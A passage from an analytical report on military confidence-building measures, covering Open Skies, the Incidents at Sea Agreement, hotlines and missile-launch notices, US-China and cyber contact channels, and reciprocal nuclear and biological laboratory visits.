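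The dispute over flights near Georgia was more about borders than about what the cameras might find. The treaty keeps flights at least 10 km from the border of a state that isn't a member. After its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia recognised the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states, and from 2010 it used this rule to ban flights along its border with them. Accepting the ban would have meant treating two parts of Georgia as foreign countries. Georgia responded in 2012 by banning Russian flights over its territory. The dispute spread until members couldn't agree on quotas for 2018, and no regular quota flights took place that year.

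In 2017 the United States imposed its own restrictions, limiting the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and withdrawing overnight accommodation at two air bases. The same year, Russia cut the number of airfields open to American aircraft. In 2019 Russia refused a Canadian–American flight over a large military exercise. It cited flight safety and said the Americans had turned down another slot, but a worried neighbour would particularly want to photograph such an exercise.

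The seriousness of these restrictions is open to dispute. The published State Department reports for 2005 to 2017 expressed concern without formally finding Russia in violation. The 2018 report, the first drafted entirely under the Trump administration, did find Russia in violation, although by then the Georgian restriction was eight years old and the Kaliningrad restriction was four years old. The allies agreed that Russia was restricting flights improperly, but Davis found no ally that thought this was enough to endanger the treaty.

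### Was Russia mapping targets?

When the United States announced its withdrawal on 21 May 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said Russia appeared to be using Open Skies images to help target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with precision-guided conventional weapons. American officers had worried for years about what Russia could learn from better cameras. Russia asked in 2016 to put digital sensors on its Tu-154 observation aircraft, and critics quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) said these would give the Russians more precise intelligence.

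The cameras are a weak basis for the charge. They were commercial models within the 30 cm limit, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the change from film to digital added no new capability. The treaty also allowed photography of civilian sites, such as power stations and railways, as well as military ones. Pompeo alleged that Russia misused the pictures, but Washington didn't publish evidence that would let outsiders judge this. It is plausible that Russian planners used them, since Russia had weaker satellites than the United States and might have learned something from images that added nothing to what the Pentagon knew.

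### Flights compared with satellites

The United States also argued that satellites had made the flights unnecessary. By 2020, customers could buy satellite images with a resolution of 25 cm, finer than the treaty allowed.

| | Open Skies flight | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of the state below | Required | Not required |
| Optical detail | 30 cm at best | 25 cm from commercial operators; military limits are secret |
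| Route | Chosen by the visitors, agreed with the host | Set by the orbit |
| Cloud | Aircraft can fly below it, down to the minimum height | Blocks optical cameras |
| Who holds the images | Visitors, host and any member that asks | The operator and its customers |

The allies replied that most of them had no reconnaissance satellites. George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, called the flights "their only means of alleviating security concerns through timely overhead imagery". The German foreign policy institute SWP (2020) argued that independent observation mattered most to allies in regions of tension. Without the flights, a government near Russia might have to depend on images that the United States chose to share, or could share only in secret.

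Shultz's "only means" became harder to defend as commercial satellite images got cheaper and sharper. The argument about shared evidence has held up better. Although satellites are more useful for finding out what a rival is doing, agreed flights produce evidence that is harder for the rival to deny. Russia can dismiss a satellite image from an American company as faked or misdated. It would find this harder with a picture taken while its own officers were on the aircraft, if they had watched the film being sealed and Russia held a copy.

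### Two withdrawals

The American withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020, after the required six months' notice. Ten NATO members and two partner countries regretted the decision, though they shared American concerns about Russia's conduct. Sixteen retired European commanders and defence ministers, including a former head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, warned that after the exit Russia could still watch American forces in Europe, while the United States could no longer fly over Russia.

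Russia feared that, with the United States out of the treaty, America's allies would keep flying over Russia and pass the images to Washington. It asked the remaining members to guarantee that they wouldn't share the images, and gave the lack of such guarantees as a reason when it announced its own withdrawal on 15 January 2021. The right to share images had reassured Russia while every country that received them also had to accept Russian flights. After the United States left, it could receive images of Russia without allowing Russian flights over its own territory.

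Joe Biden had criticised the withdrawal as a candidate, but his administration told Moscow on 27 May 2021 that it would not rejoin. It had told allies that rejoining while Russia was violating the treaty could send the wrong message. President Vladimir Putin signed the law on Russia's exit on 7 June (Isachenkov, 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*). Russia left that December, so no government could request an Open Skies flight over Russia in the last two months before the invasion of Ukraine.

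### The treaty in 2026

The treaty remains in force among 32 states, and they still use it. Bosnia and Herzegovina's defence ministry announced three flights over the country in 2026: a German-led flight in May (Dnevni avaz, *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom po Ugovoru „Otvoreno nebo“*); one in June with Turkish, British and Slovak teams (RTV Slon, *Ministarstvo odbrane BiH najavilo nadzorni let od 15. do 19. juna*); and a Romanian-led flight in September (RTV Slon, *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH*). For each, the ministry said that Bosnian specialists would inspect the sensors first, a Bosnian team would join the crew, and citizens had no reason to be alarmed.

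All the visiting countries belong to NATO, and none was flying over a military rival. To return, Russia or the United States would probably have to apply to the consultative commission, which decides by consensus. Ukraine is a member, so it could block a Russian application.

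## Incidents at sea, hotlines and cyber contact points

The Vienna Document and Open Skies help governments see where a rival's forces are and roughly what they are doing, but they are little help to a ship's captain who has a minute or two to decide whether an approaching bomber is attacking or showing off. American and Soviet crews often faced this problem in the 1960s. Soviet ships disrupted American exercises and deliberately bumped American vessels, Soviet aircraft flew mock attacks, and the Americans sometimes did the same. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes by the American aircraft carrier *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. A Soviet commander who knew only that the aircraft had gone silent might have thought the Americans had shot it down.

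The United States had proposed talks that March, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions because they kept the discussion practical and away from political attention. On 25 May 1972, four years to the day after the crash, US Navy Secretary John Warner and Soviet Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA). CNAS later used it as the model for a proposed agreement on autonomous systems.

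### Rules, signals and a closed yearly review

INCSEA regulates what crews may do near each other on and over the high seas:

- Ships keep far enough apart to avoid a collision and don't get in the way of the other navy's formations.
- A ship may follow and watch another, but must not embarrass or endanger it.
- Crews don't simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges.
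- Pilots approach with caution, especially when a carrier is launching or recovering aircraft, and don't perform aerobatics over ships.

The second rule treats surveillance as normal. Both navies wanted to watch each other, and INCSEA made this safer without letting either side see anything it couldn't already see from open water. So Khrushchev's objection that Open Skies would help the other side's intelligence service had little force against INCSEA.

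The navies also agreed on a table of signals, so that a ship could indicate, for example, that it was towing survey equipment. Another captain then knows why the ship won't turn, and the ship has revealed little he couldn't have learned by watching. Each side also warns sailors and pilots of planned dangers such as missile firings, normally three to five days ahead.

A navy that thinks the other has broken a rule complains through the naval attachés, the officers posted to each embassy, rather than the foreign ministries. Once a year, delegations led by naval officers review the complaints behind closed doors. The Americans stamped their papers for these meetings "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY", according to an article on Chinese and American encounters for the U.S. Naval Institute. An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting, as he probably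 would not have in public, that one of his pilots had violated the agreement and would be punished.

### How much of the fall in incidents was due to the agreement?

Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports that incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. His figures come from an article by a retired American admiral and are rough, because the count depends on which encounters crews choose to report. In 2022 the U.S. Navy was still complaining that its units under-reported incidents with Russia, although its rules require a report within 15 days.

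Other things changed in the early 1970s. A U.S. Naval Institute article on the agreement's origins attributes the earlier incidents to the Soviet naval build-up, the American war in Vietnam and the closeness of the two fleets. The build-up continued after 1972, but American forces left Vietnam in 1973, and relations between the two governments were improving anyway.

Nobody has published the number of close encounters between the fleets, so the share that produced an incident is unknown. Suppose there were 1,000 encounters a year before the agreement and 667 two years later. The share that produced an incident would then have fallen from 10% to about 6%, a drop of 40%, compared with a 60% drop in the number of incidents. Some of that 40% could still be due to the better political climate.

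The results of particular complaints are better evidence. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, the Soviet navy harassed the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the INCSEA procedure. In the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), the American fleet commander recalls telling the Soviets to "cut it out", "and they did". Also in 1983, Navy Secretary John Lehman said that patterns of Soviet harassment had stopped once the Americans raised them at the yearly review. He said the Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints. Lehman was praising a process his department ran, but his account includes a concession by his own side.

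The closed review also survived a serious political crisis. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans recorded six alleged violations in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and two more incidents followed that month. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the May review in Moscow, according to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022). A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was where the United States could seek redress for violations, and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach. The delegation went but declined the more lavish entertainment, and its Soviet hosts kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

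INCSEA probably deserves a good part of the credit for the fall, though nobody can say how much. It worked less well where the two governments disagreed about whose waters they were in. In February 1988, Soviet warships bumped two American ships off Crimea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed and the United States insisted it had a right to pass through. The rules also don't stop a crew whose superiors want it to intimidate the other side. In April 2016, Russian jets repeatedly buzzed the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, one of them at an estimated 30 feet. Stars and Stripes (2016) reported that the two navies met in Naples that June and reaffirmed the agreement. They did not meet in 2020 because of the pandemic but met again in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

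### Hotlines and launch notices

The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teletype, which sent typed text, not a red telephone. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, so each government could translate the other's exact words carefully. Operators exchanged test messages every hour. Leaders first used the line in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson sent Moscow a message that the aircraft leaving American carriers were going to investigate. Soviet ships nearby could see the aircraft, and the explanation reached Moscow in time to be useful.

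A hotline between leaders isn't suited to routine notices, and by the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had many to send. Warner, by then a senator, and his colleague Sam Nunn pressed for separate centres to handle them. On 15 September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened the following April. The American centre is in the State Department and its counterpart is in the Russian defence ministry.

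| Channel | Sender and recipient | Content and format | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | One leader to the other | Free text in the sender's language | Whenever needed |
| INCSEA complaints, 1972 | One navy to the other, through attachés | Account of a particular incident | After the event |
| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | One national centre to the other | Notices in agreed formats, at first by fax | As each agreement requires |
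| Missile-launch notices, 1988 | The same two centres | Planned date, launch area and impact area | At least 24 hours before |

The protocols to the 1987 agreement, which the U.S. State Department has published, specify the communications link in detail. Both centres used the same make and model of fax machine, connected by one satellite circuit from each side's system. A page took roughly a minute to send at 4,800 bits per second. Operators could also type to each other to fix transmission problems. The governments kept the traffic confidential and met at least once a year to discuss how the link was working. The centres had no role in managing crises, which governments continued to handle through diplomats and the hotline. Either side could send extra messages as a sign of goodwill.

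The 1988 agreement on missile launches gave the centres one of their main jobs. Before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, each side tells the other the planned date, the launch area and where the warheads should land. The notice is valid for four days, so bad weather doesn't require a new one. For a launch from land, the sender gives the precise area, but for a launch from a submarine it gives only a general one, to avoid revealing the submarine's position.

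The receiving state can check a launch notice almost at once, because its satellites detect the missile's heat and its radars estimate where it will land. An attacker could announce a false test, but one missile flying towards an empty test range is hard to mistake for the start of a nuclear war, and a second missile heading elsewhere would show that the notice was false. Launch notices work much better than the exercise notices described earlier because the recipient can check the most important part itself.

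*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper et al., 2026) finds no reported disruption since 1988 in the missile launch notices that the United States and Russia send each other. Russia says it kept sending them after February 2023, when it stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals. New START expired in February 2026, and neither government has since accused the other of failing to send notices. Because the messages are confidential, this lack of accusations is the main public evidence that the exchange continues.

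In November 2024, Russia notified Washington before it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The notice lowered the chance that American officers would mistake the launch for an attack on NATO, though it did not protect the people of Dnipro.

### Messages that arrived too late or not at all

In January 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American submarine-launched missile. Norway wasn't party to the 1988 agreement, but it had written to Russia's foreign ministry about the launch weeks earlier. The office that received the letter had no duty to pass it to the radar crews, and the warning never reached them. A specialised centre makes this kind of failure less likely because its staff know who needs each type of notice.

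India and Pakistan had hotlines and a 2005 agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile tests when India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile on 9 March 2022. The missile flew more than 100 km into Pakistani airspace and crashed. The agreement doesn't cover cruise missiles, and Alberque and colleagues report that India didn't use its hotlines and acknowledged the accident about two days later at a press conference. Some Pakistani leaders still think the launch was deliberate. India could have called within minutes, but its officials would first have had to establish what had happened and decide whether to admit it to a rival. An agreed format for reporting accidental launches might have made that decision easier, because officers would have had a standing duty to report.

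Regular use also helps, because staff who exchange notices every week know that the equipment works and what a normal message looks like. A line used only in emergencies is harder to trust, and using it can itself signal alarm. The United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START alone, by the State Department's count.

More ambitious channels have fared worse. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from their early-warning systems around the clock. It might have caught errors that launch notices miss, such as a radar reporting a missile that doesn't exist. But the two governments argued over liability, tax, funding and, above all, American missile defences, and the centre never opened. Launch notices continued despite the same arguments, probably because they require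 little of either side and don't depend on settling anything else first.

### American and Chinese channels

The United States and China have a record of accidents and refusals, but they have also signed several agreements. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 commits them to yearly talks on safety at sea, supported by working groups, but it contains no rules of conduct. A telephone link between the defence ministries followed in 2008, with calls requiring 48 hours' notice except in an emergency.

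In late 2014 the two ministries signed one memorandum on announcing major military activities and another on behaviour when ships meet, and in 2015 they added an annex on aircraft. The rules of behaviour closely resemble INCSEA's, including the ban on simulated attacks. The memorandum on announcements doesn't oblige either side to announce any particular activity. Both memoranda are voluntary, and the Atlantic Council's *Build Cooperation Cycles, Not Security Spirals* (2021) found it unclear how successful they had been.

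These channels have often failed when one side most wanted to talk. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft about 70 miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed on the island, where China held them for eleven days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach officials who didn't take his calls. The 1998 agreement was in force, but the special meeting about the collision didn't take place until September.

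After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China's defence ministry declined, saying the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. China had already broken off most defence contacts in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. Most did not resume until Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in November 2023.

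American officials tend to blame the way Beijing uses military contacts. The Pentagon has described them as a tool for rewarding or punishing the United States, and Admiral Samuel Paparo said he believed Chinese crews were acting on orders to be more aggressive. Another explanation is that officers need approval from the Communist Party before speaking directly to Americans. If so, a defence ministry can promise to keep a phone line open but lack the authority to answer it. The U.S. Naval Institute article on China therefore suggests a national-level agreement like INCSEA, rather than another between ministries.

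Chinese officials object to the purpose of the rules. The retired Chinese officer Zhou Bo, in *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, describes two decades of talks in which the Americans asked how to make close encounters safer and the Chinese answered that encounters in "Chinese waters" should stop. On this view, a rule about how a fighter may approach a reconnaissance aircraft implies that the aircraft has a right to be there. Beijing said after the 2001 collision that such flights near its coast threatened its security. Washington replied that they were lawful, because a coastal state's rights over fish and minerals out to 200 nautical miles don't let it exclude foreign military forces. Most governments are closer to the American position, though several share China's.

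Beijing also worries that safer encounters will lead to more of them. If an agreement halved the risk of collision in each encounter and the United States responded by flying twice as often, the expected number of collisions would stay the same, but China would have twice as many reconnaissance flights off its coast. No published evidence shows that rules of conduct have had this effect. But China may reasonably see some risk as useful if it discourages the flights, which would explain why it signs safety agreements and then applies them selectively. It has refused to apply the 2014 and 2015 rules in parts of the South China Sea that it claims.

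The Soviet Union had less reason to make this complaint because both navies operated off each other's coasts and both wanted to keep the oceans open. China mostly meets American forces near its own coast, so a rule that protects surveillance favours the United States. Pedrozo opposed a Chinese INCSEA partly because the two countries couldn't agree on the law of the sea. He also argued that it would not cover many of the vessels involved. When five Chinese ships blocked the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* in March 2009, only one belonged to the navy, while two were civilian government vessels and two were cargo ships. His argument that signing would flatter a weak navy is less convincing now that China has more warships than the United States.

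Neither China nor the United States wanted to copy the Soviet arrangement openly. Alberque and colleagues attribute the reluctance to China, which said that an INCSEA implied a hostile relationship, but American negotiators in the 1990s also wanted to avoid the name because of its Cold War associations. The United States has also broken off talks. It postponed the 1985 INCSEA review for six months after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany, and the first Trump administration dropped a dialogue with China on strategic security.

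Some contacts between the American and Chinese militaries do work. Their officers have held up to 40 safety meetings in a year, and China used the defence telephone link on its own initiative for the first time in 2019. China has exchanged missile-launch notices with Russia under a 2009 agreement, so it doesn't object to such notices in principle. Alberque and colleagues think it avoids a similar agreement with Washington partly because American intelligence would learn from advance warnings when to watch. But China did notify the United States and several other countries in September 2024, before its first test of an intercontinental missile over the Pacific since 1980. If Beijing fears surveillance more than misunderstanding, it is more likely to accept a request to announce only tests that other countries will detect anyway than a general duty to announce military activities.

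### Contact points for cyber incidents

Cyber measures are the closest precedent for software. In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended their risk reduction centres to cyber incidents, and that December the OSCE states adopted a first list of voluntary cyber measures. The current list of 16, in Permanent Council Decision No. 1202 (2016), covers national strategies, consultations over incidents that could cause tension, protection of critical infrastructure and reports of software vulnerabilities. Each state is asked to name a contact point, update its details every year and report any change within 30 days.

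The United Nations opened a similar directory to all its members in May 2024. A government can name a diplomat to handle the political side of an incident and a technical expert who can trace malicious traffic or help stop it. More than 100 of the 193 member states had joined by 2025. The UN secretariat sends test messages every six months to find outdated contacts, and in 2025 it ran the first simulated incident. A reply to a test message proves that someone reads the inbox, but not that they could find out the same evening whether their own intelligence service was behind an intrusion.

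States have named and tested these contacts in many more publicly known cases than rivals have used them to calm a crisis. The clearest use of a cyber channel between rivals came on 31 October 2016, when the Obama administration warned Russia through the risk reduction centres about interference in the American election. By then Russian intelligence had stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails. The Russians had no misunderstanding to clear up, so the warning served as a threat and offered little reassurance.

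Cooperation against criminals has gone a little better. Presidents Biden and Putin agreed in June 2021 that their experts would discuss ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of the REvil ransomware gang, saying it had acted on an American request. The talks collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine. The missile notices continued through the war, which suggests that a channel that depends on regular political favours is more fragile than one that carries routine messages.

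Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, is harder in cyberspace than at sea. A warship has a hull number, and a missile leaves a trail from its launch site. Hackers can route an attack through computers in other countries and copy somebody else's code. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained features that pointed to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

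A government that asks through a contact point whether a rival is responsible for an intrusion will probably hear a denial, and it has little way to check the answer. A question specific enough to be useful may also reveal how the government detected the intruder, which helps the intruder hide next time. These problems are smaller when the government asks for practical help instead. A technical contact can disconnect a server that is attacking a hospital abroad even if the two governments haven't agreed on who controls it, and the hospital can see whether the attack has stopped.

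## Reciprocal visits to nuclear and biological laboratories

Experts who visit the laboratory where a rival would make a suspected weapon can look around, take measurements and question the staff. They can do none of this when the rival only sends a denial through a cyber contact point. But the host risks more than it does at a military exercise, because visitors may learn things that help them build the same weapon or defend against it.

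### Measuring each other's explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country had ratified it by 1987, because they disagreed about how to check the limit. Seismometers abroad could detect a test, but the same bomb shakes the ground more in hard rock than in loose rock, so a distant country could only estimate the bomb's yield. In an invented example, a reading of 120 kilotons that is accurate to within a factor of 1.5 could mean anything from 80 to 180 kilotons, so the test may or may not have broken the limit. If the reading were accurate to within a factor of 1.2, the range would be 100 to 144 kilotons, below the limit.

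The United States wanted to use a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb, the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. The Soviet Union preferred seismic methods, which didn't bring foreigners so close. Weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, and the two sides decided to compare the methods on real explosions in what they called the Joint Verification Experiment.

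The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to let the other measure a test of 100 to 150 kilotons on its territory, after preparatory visits to both sites. The Americans flew 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment to the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The Soviets also invited them to bring their own drilling rig, so the Americans didn't have to rely on a hole the Soviets had drilled. Both teams measured the Nevada explosion on 17 August 1988 and the Semipalatinsk explosion on 14 September.

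The visitors saw the test site, the rock and the preparations, but neither method required them to look inside the bomb. The manager of the Nevada site told the Los Angeles Times that the $25 million American test was held only to demonstrate the monitoring equipment. The hosts could therefore presumably choose a device that would reveal little.

On the day of the second test, the White House called CORRTEX effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). It was promoting its preferred method, so the better evidence is that the two governments agreed on a verification protocol and brought the treaty into force in 1990. They had little time to use the protocol, since both had stopped testing by the end of 1992.

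### Americans at China's test site

American and Chinese weapons scientists began visiting each other under far fewer rules. In 1982 Yang Fujia, a Shanghai physicist with ties to China's bomb programme, arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, to see the Lop Nur test site. Agnew walked through the tunnels, picked up rock samples and took them home for Los Alamos to analyse.

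Five more Americans toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites in June 1990. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that three of the five were associated with intelligence analysis and that the Chinese knew they weren't full-fledged weapons scientists. What the American visitors learned about the rock and tunnel depths later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese tests more precisely, according to the journal of AFSA, the American diplomats' association.

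The Chinese saw less in return. In February 1994 a delegation toured the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, but the Department of Energy refused its request to visit the Nevada test site. That October, Hecker and four colleagues spent a week with China's weapons designers at Mianyang, in Sichuan. China exploded a bomb at Lop Nur that week, but Hecker only learned of it later.

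The two countries then set up a formal exchange with much tighter limits. Prindle (1998), who managed Sandia's part, describes its rules from the American side in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. The scientists kept mainly to arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, six American government bodies supervised them, and each country contributed its own equipment and work. The main project, a week-long demonstration near Beijing in June 1998, showed how to guard and account for nuclear material in a vault, which both sides could learn without discussing warhead design. The Chinese supplied the room, the material and the measuring instruments, and the Americans supplied sensors, alarms and software.

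It can be hard to predict which information is sensitive. In 1996 the Americans proposed that scientists record mining explosions in both countries, to help monitors of the planned test ban distinguish such explosions from nuclear tests. The Chinese institute that had conducted nuclear tests declined because it feared revealing the yields of past ones. The fear was reasonable, because a mining blast of known size shows how strongly the local rock carries shock waves, and a foreign analyst could use that to re-estimate the yields from old recordings of nuclear tests.

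### The Cox report and the scientists' reply

The exchange ended because of a congressional investigation that was originally about something else. In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to find out whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. In mid-October its staff learned that China had obtained design information about the W-88, an advanced American submarine warhead. A Chinese informant who approached the CIA uninvited had revealed the loss in 1995.

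The Cox committee heard testimony about nuclear espionage at two hearings. It approved its report unanimously on 30 December 1998, and the public version appeared in May 1999. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*, the committee concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven warheads, which gave it design information "on a par with our own". China's foreign ministry denied any theft. The Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* called the record on nuclear espionage much thinner than that on satellites.

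The committee also suggested that American and Chinese weapons scientists had met without proper controls. Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist, disputed this in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, writing that elaborate controls had been in place from the beginning. His reply was part of a wider critique from Stanford University by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*. Its main objections on nuclear weapons were these:

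- The committee offered no foundation for its list of stolen designs except the walk-in's data on one system.
- It didn't trace any Chinese weapon to American information, or separate what China had stolen from what it had published sources for or had worked out itself.
- China was extremely unlikely to produce a new generation of warheads from stolen data without nuclear tests.

The last objection is weaker than it looks. China had the W-88 information by 1995 and kept testing until July 1996, so it had some chance to try out what it had learned. The critics also had their own interests, since Di Capua worked at one of the accused laboratories and the volume's editor, Michael May, had directed it.

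A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reached a more limited conclusion. It found that China had obtained classified information through espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. But it couldn't determine how much of China's progress came from spying, conversations with foreign scientists, publications or its own research. The panel thought China had more likely used American information in its own designs than copied American warheads.

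The formal exchange's first workshops took place in 1996 and its joint projects began in 1997, so they can't have been the source of the information that the walk-in revealed in 1995. The dates don't rule out the looser visits of the 1980s and early 1990s as a source, although Hecker writes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

Hecker describes a different loss, which secrecy rules could hardly have prevented. He thinks China cared less about particular designs than about how American laboratories recruited scientists, organised research and checked computer models against experiments. He sees this as a reason to take Chinese ability seriously, but he still thinks cooperation was right. A critic could fairly answer that, even without any theft of documents, the visits helped a rival build a better weapons laboratory.

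China broke off contacts with the American laboratories after the Cox report. When both sides explored resuming them in 2004, the general in charge of China's programme wanted a letter stating that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". The American official responsible, Linton Brooks, could get his government to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Hecker's Chinese counterpart told him that the wording mattered because many people in China had believed the report, and the country's weapons pioneers felt that it had made them look like thieves in front of their own families.

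Work with China's civilian nuclear institutes resumed, and it improved security at nuclear sites. The weapons laboratories never restored their exchange, and the United States lost one of its few ways to learn about China's weapons complex. The two sides had also begun to discuss how to prevent warhead accidents, and that discussion ended.

### Declarations that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Its members agreed in 1986 to send each other information every year and expanded the list in 1991. The forms, due by 15 April, now cover:

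- laboratories with the highest level of containment, and national programmes for defence against biological weapons (Form A)
- unusual outbreaks of disease (Form B)
- policy on publishing research (Form C)
- relevant laws and regulations (Form E)
- offensive and defensive programmes since 1946 (Form F)
- factories that make vaccines for people (Form G)

States dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists, in 2011. The forms protect trade secrets by collecting little information. For instance, a government reports where a vaccine plant is and which diseases its vaccines prevent, but not how the plant makes them.

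For most of the system's history, fewer than half of the members submitted forms, and in recent years only around half or somewhat more have done so. In *BWC Confidence Building Measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list other weaknesses: doubts about whether the forms are complete and accurate, very little analysis of them, and restricted access. The United Nations' *CBM Report Submissions* page publishes a state's forms only if that state consents.

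No one is responsible for checking whether the forms are accurate. The Soviet Union took part in the early exchanges while it was running a secret weapons programme. States that say they work only on defence can also leave things out. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects that tested the limits of the treaty. Diplomats told Rissanen that the United States hadn't included the work in its declarations (*Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, 2002).

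Even so, a false form can be useful later. If a defector or a satellite reveals an undeclared laboratory, other states can point to its omission from the form, much as they can compare a brigade with its entry in the Vienna Document inventory. But someone has to find the laboratory first, and a biological weapons laboratory is much easier to hide than a brigade.

Government experts identified 21 possible ways to verify compliance with the convention in 1993, and negotiators worked on a protocol until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. A newer working group has discussed transparency and verification. It ended its December 2025 session without agreeing on a final report and planned to meet again in February 2026, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

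### The visits to Russian, American and British biological sites

In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, defected to Britain. He described a weapons programme inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The American and British governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited them to visit. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in every round of visits, gives the fullest account in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002).

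| Date | Visitors | Places | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | American and British | Four Biopreparat institutes | Hosts closed some laboratories and gave false explanations |
| December 1991 | Soviet | Three military sites and a vaccine contractor in the United States | Visitors said derelict equipment was a mothballed capability |
| November 1992 | American and British observers | Pasechnik's former institute in St Petersburg | A Russian inquiry found no current wrongdoing; the observers disagreed |
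| October 1993 and January 1994 | American and British | Four Russian non-military sites | Evidence of weapons-related work since 1975 at three of them |
| February and March 1994 | Russian | Two Pfizer sites and an animal disease centre in the United States; a British drug company | Protests from the American drug industry |

In the first round, officials at Obolensk, south of Moscow, kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories, citing quarantine rules. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff admitted to working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said their enclosed milling machines, which could grind a biological agent into a fine powder, were for grinding salt. A second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, had helped to receive the visitors and later confirmed the deception.

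The three governments tried to strengthen the arrangements for the visits in September 1992. By then Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged the Soviet programme, and Russia promised access to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as visitors respected commercial secrets. Visits to military sites were to follow. An agreement in May 1993 required hosts to explain the site's work and provide staff who could discuss its past, but it limited recordings and samples.

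The parties then argued about what counted as one site. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that worried the visitors. Russia defined a site by its legal ownership, so going next door would have used up another of the four visits allowed in a round, leaving one fewer for other locations. Russia had gained a similar advantage under the Vienna Document by counting military exercises according to their command.

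Russia's return visits shifted attention to private companies. Pfizer feared for its trade secrets and refused to admit the Russians until Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to harm Pfizer's commercial interests, but they alarmed the whole industry. The industry's trade association warned in 1998 that inspections could expose trade secrets, damage reputations and raise costs, according to BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*. Kelly says this opposition was one of the reasons the United States rejected the verification protocol in 2001.

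A similar visit to Evans Medical in Liverpool went much better. The Russians suspected the company of making anthrax, but it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. Advisers from the foreign and defence ministries helped the staff decide how to answer requests for access, and the company showed that it had done no banned work. A single case can't prove that the advice made the difference, since Evans may also have had fewer secrets to protect than Pfizer.

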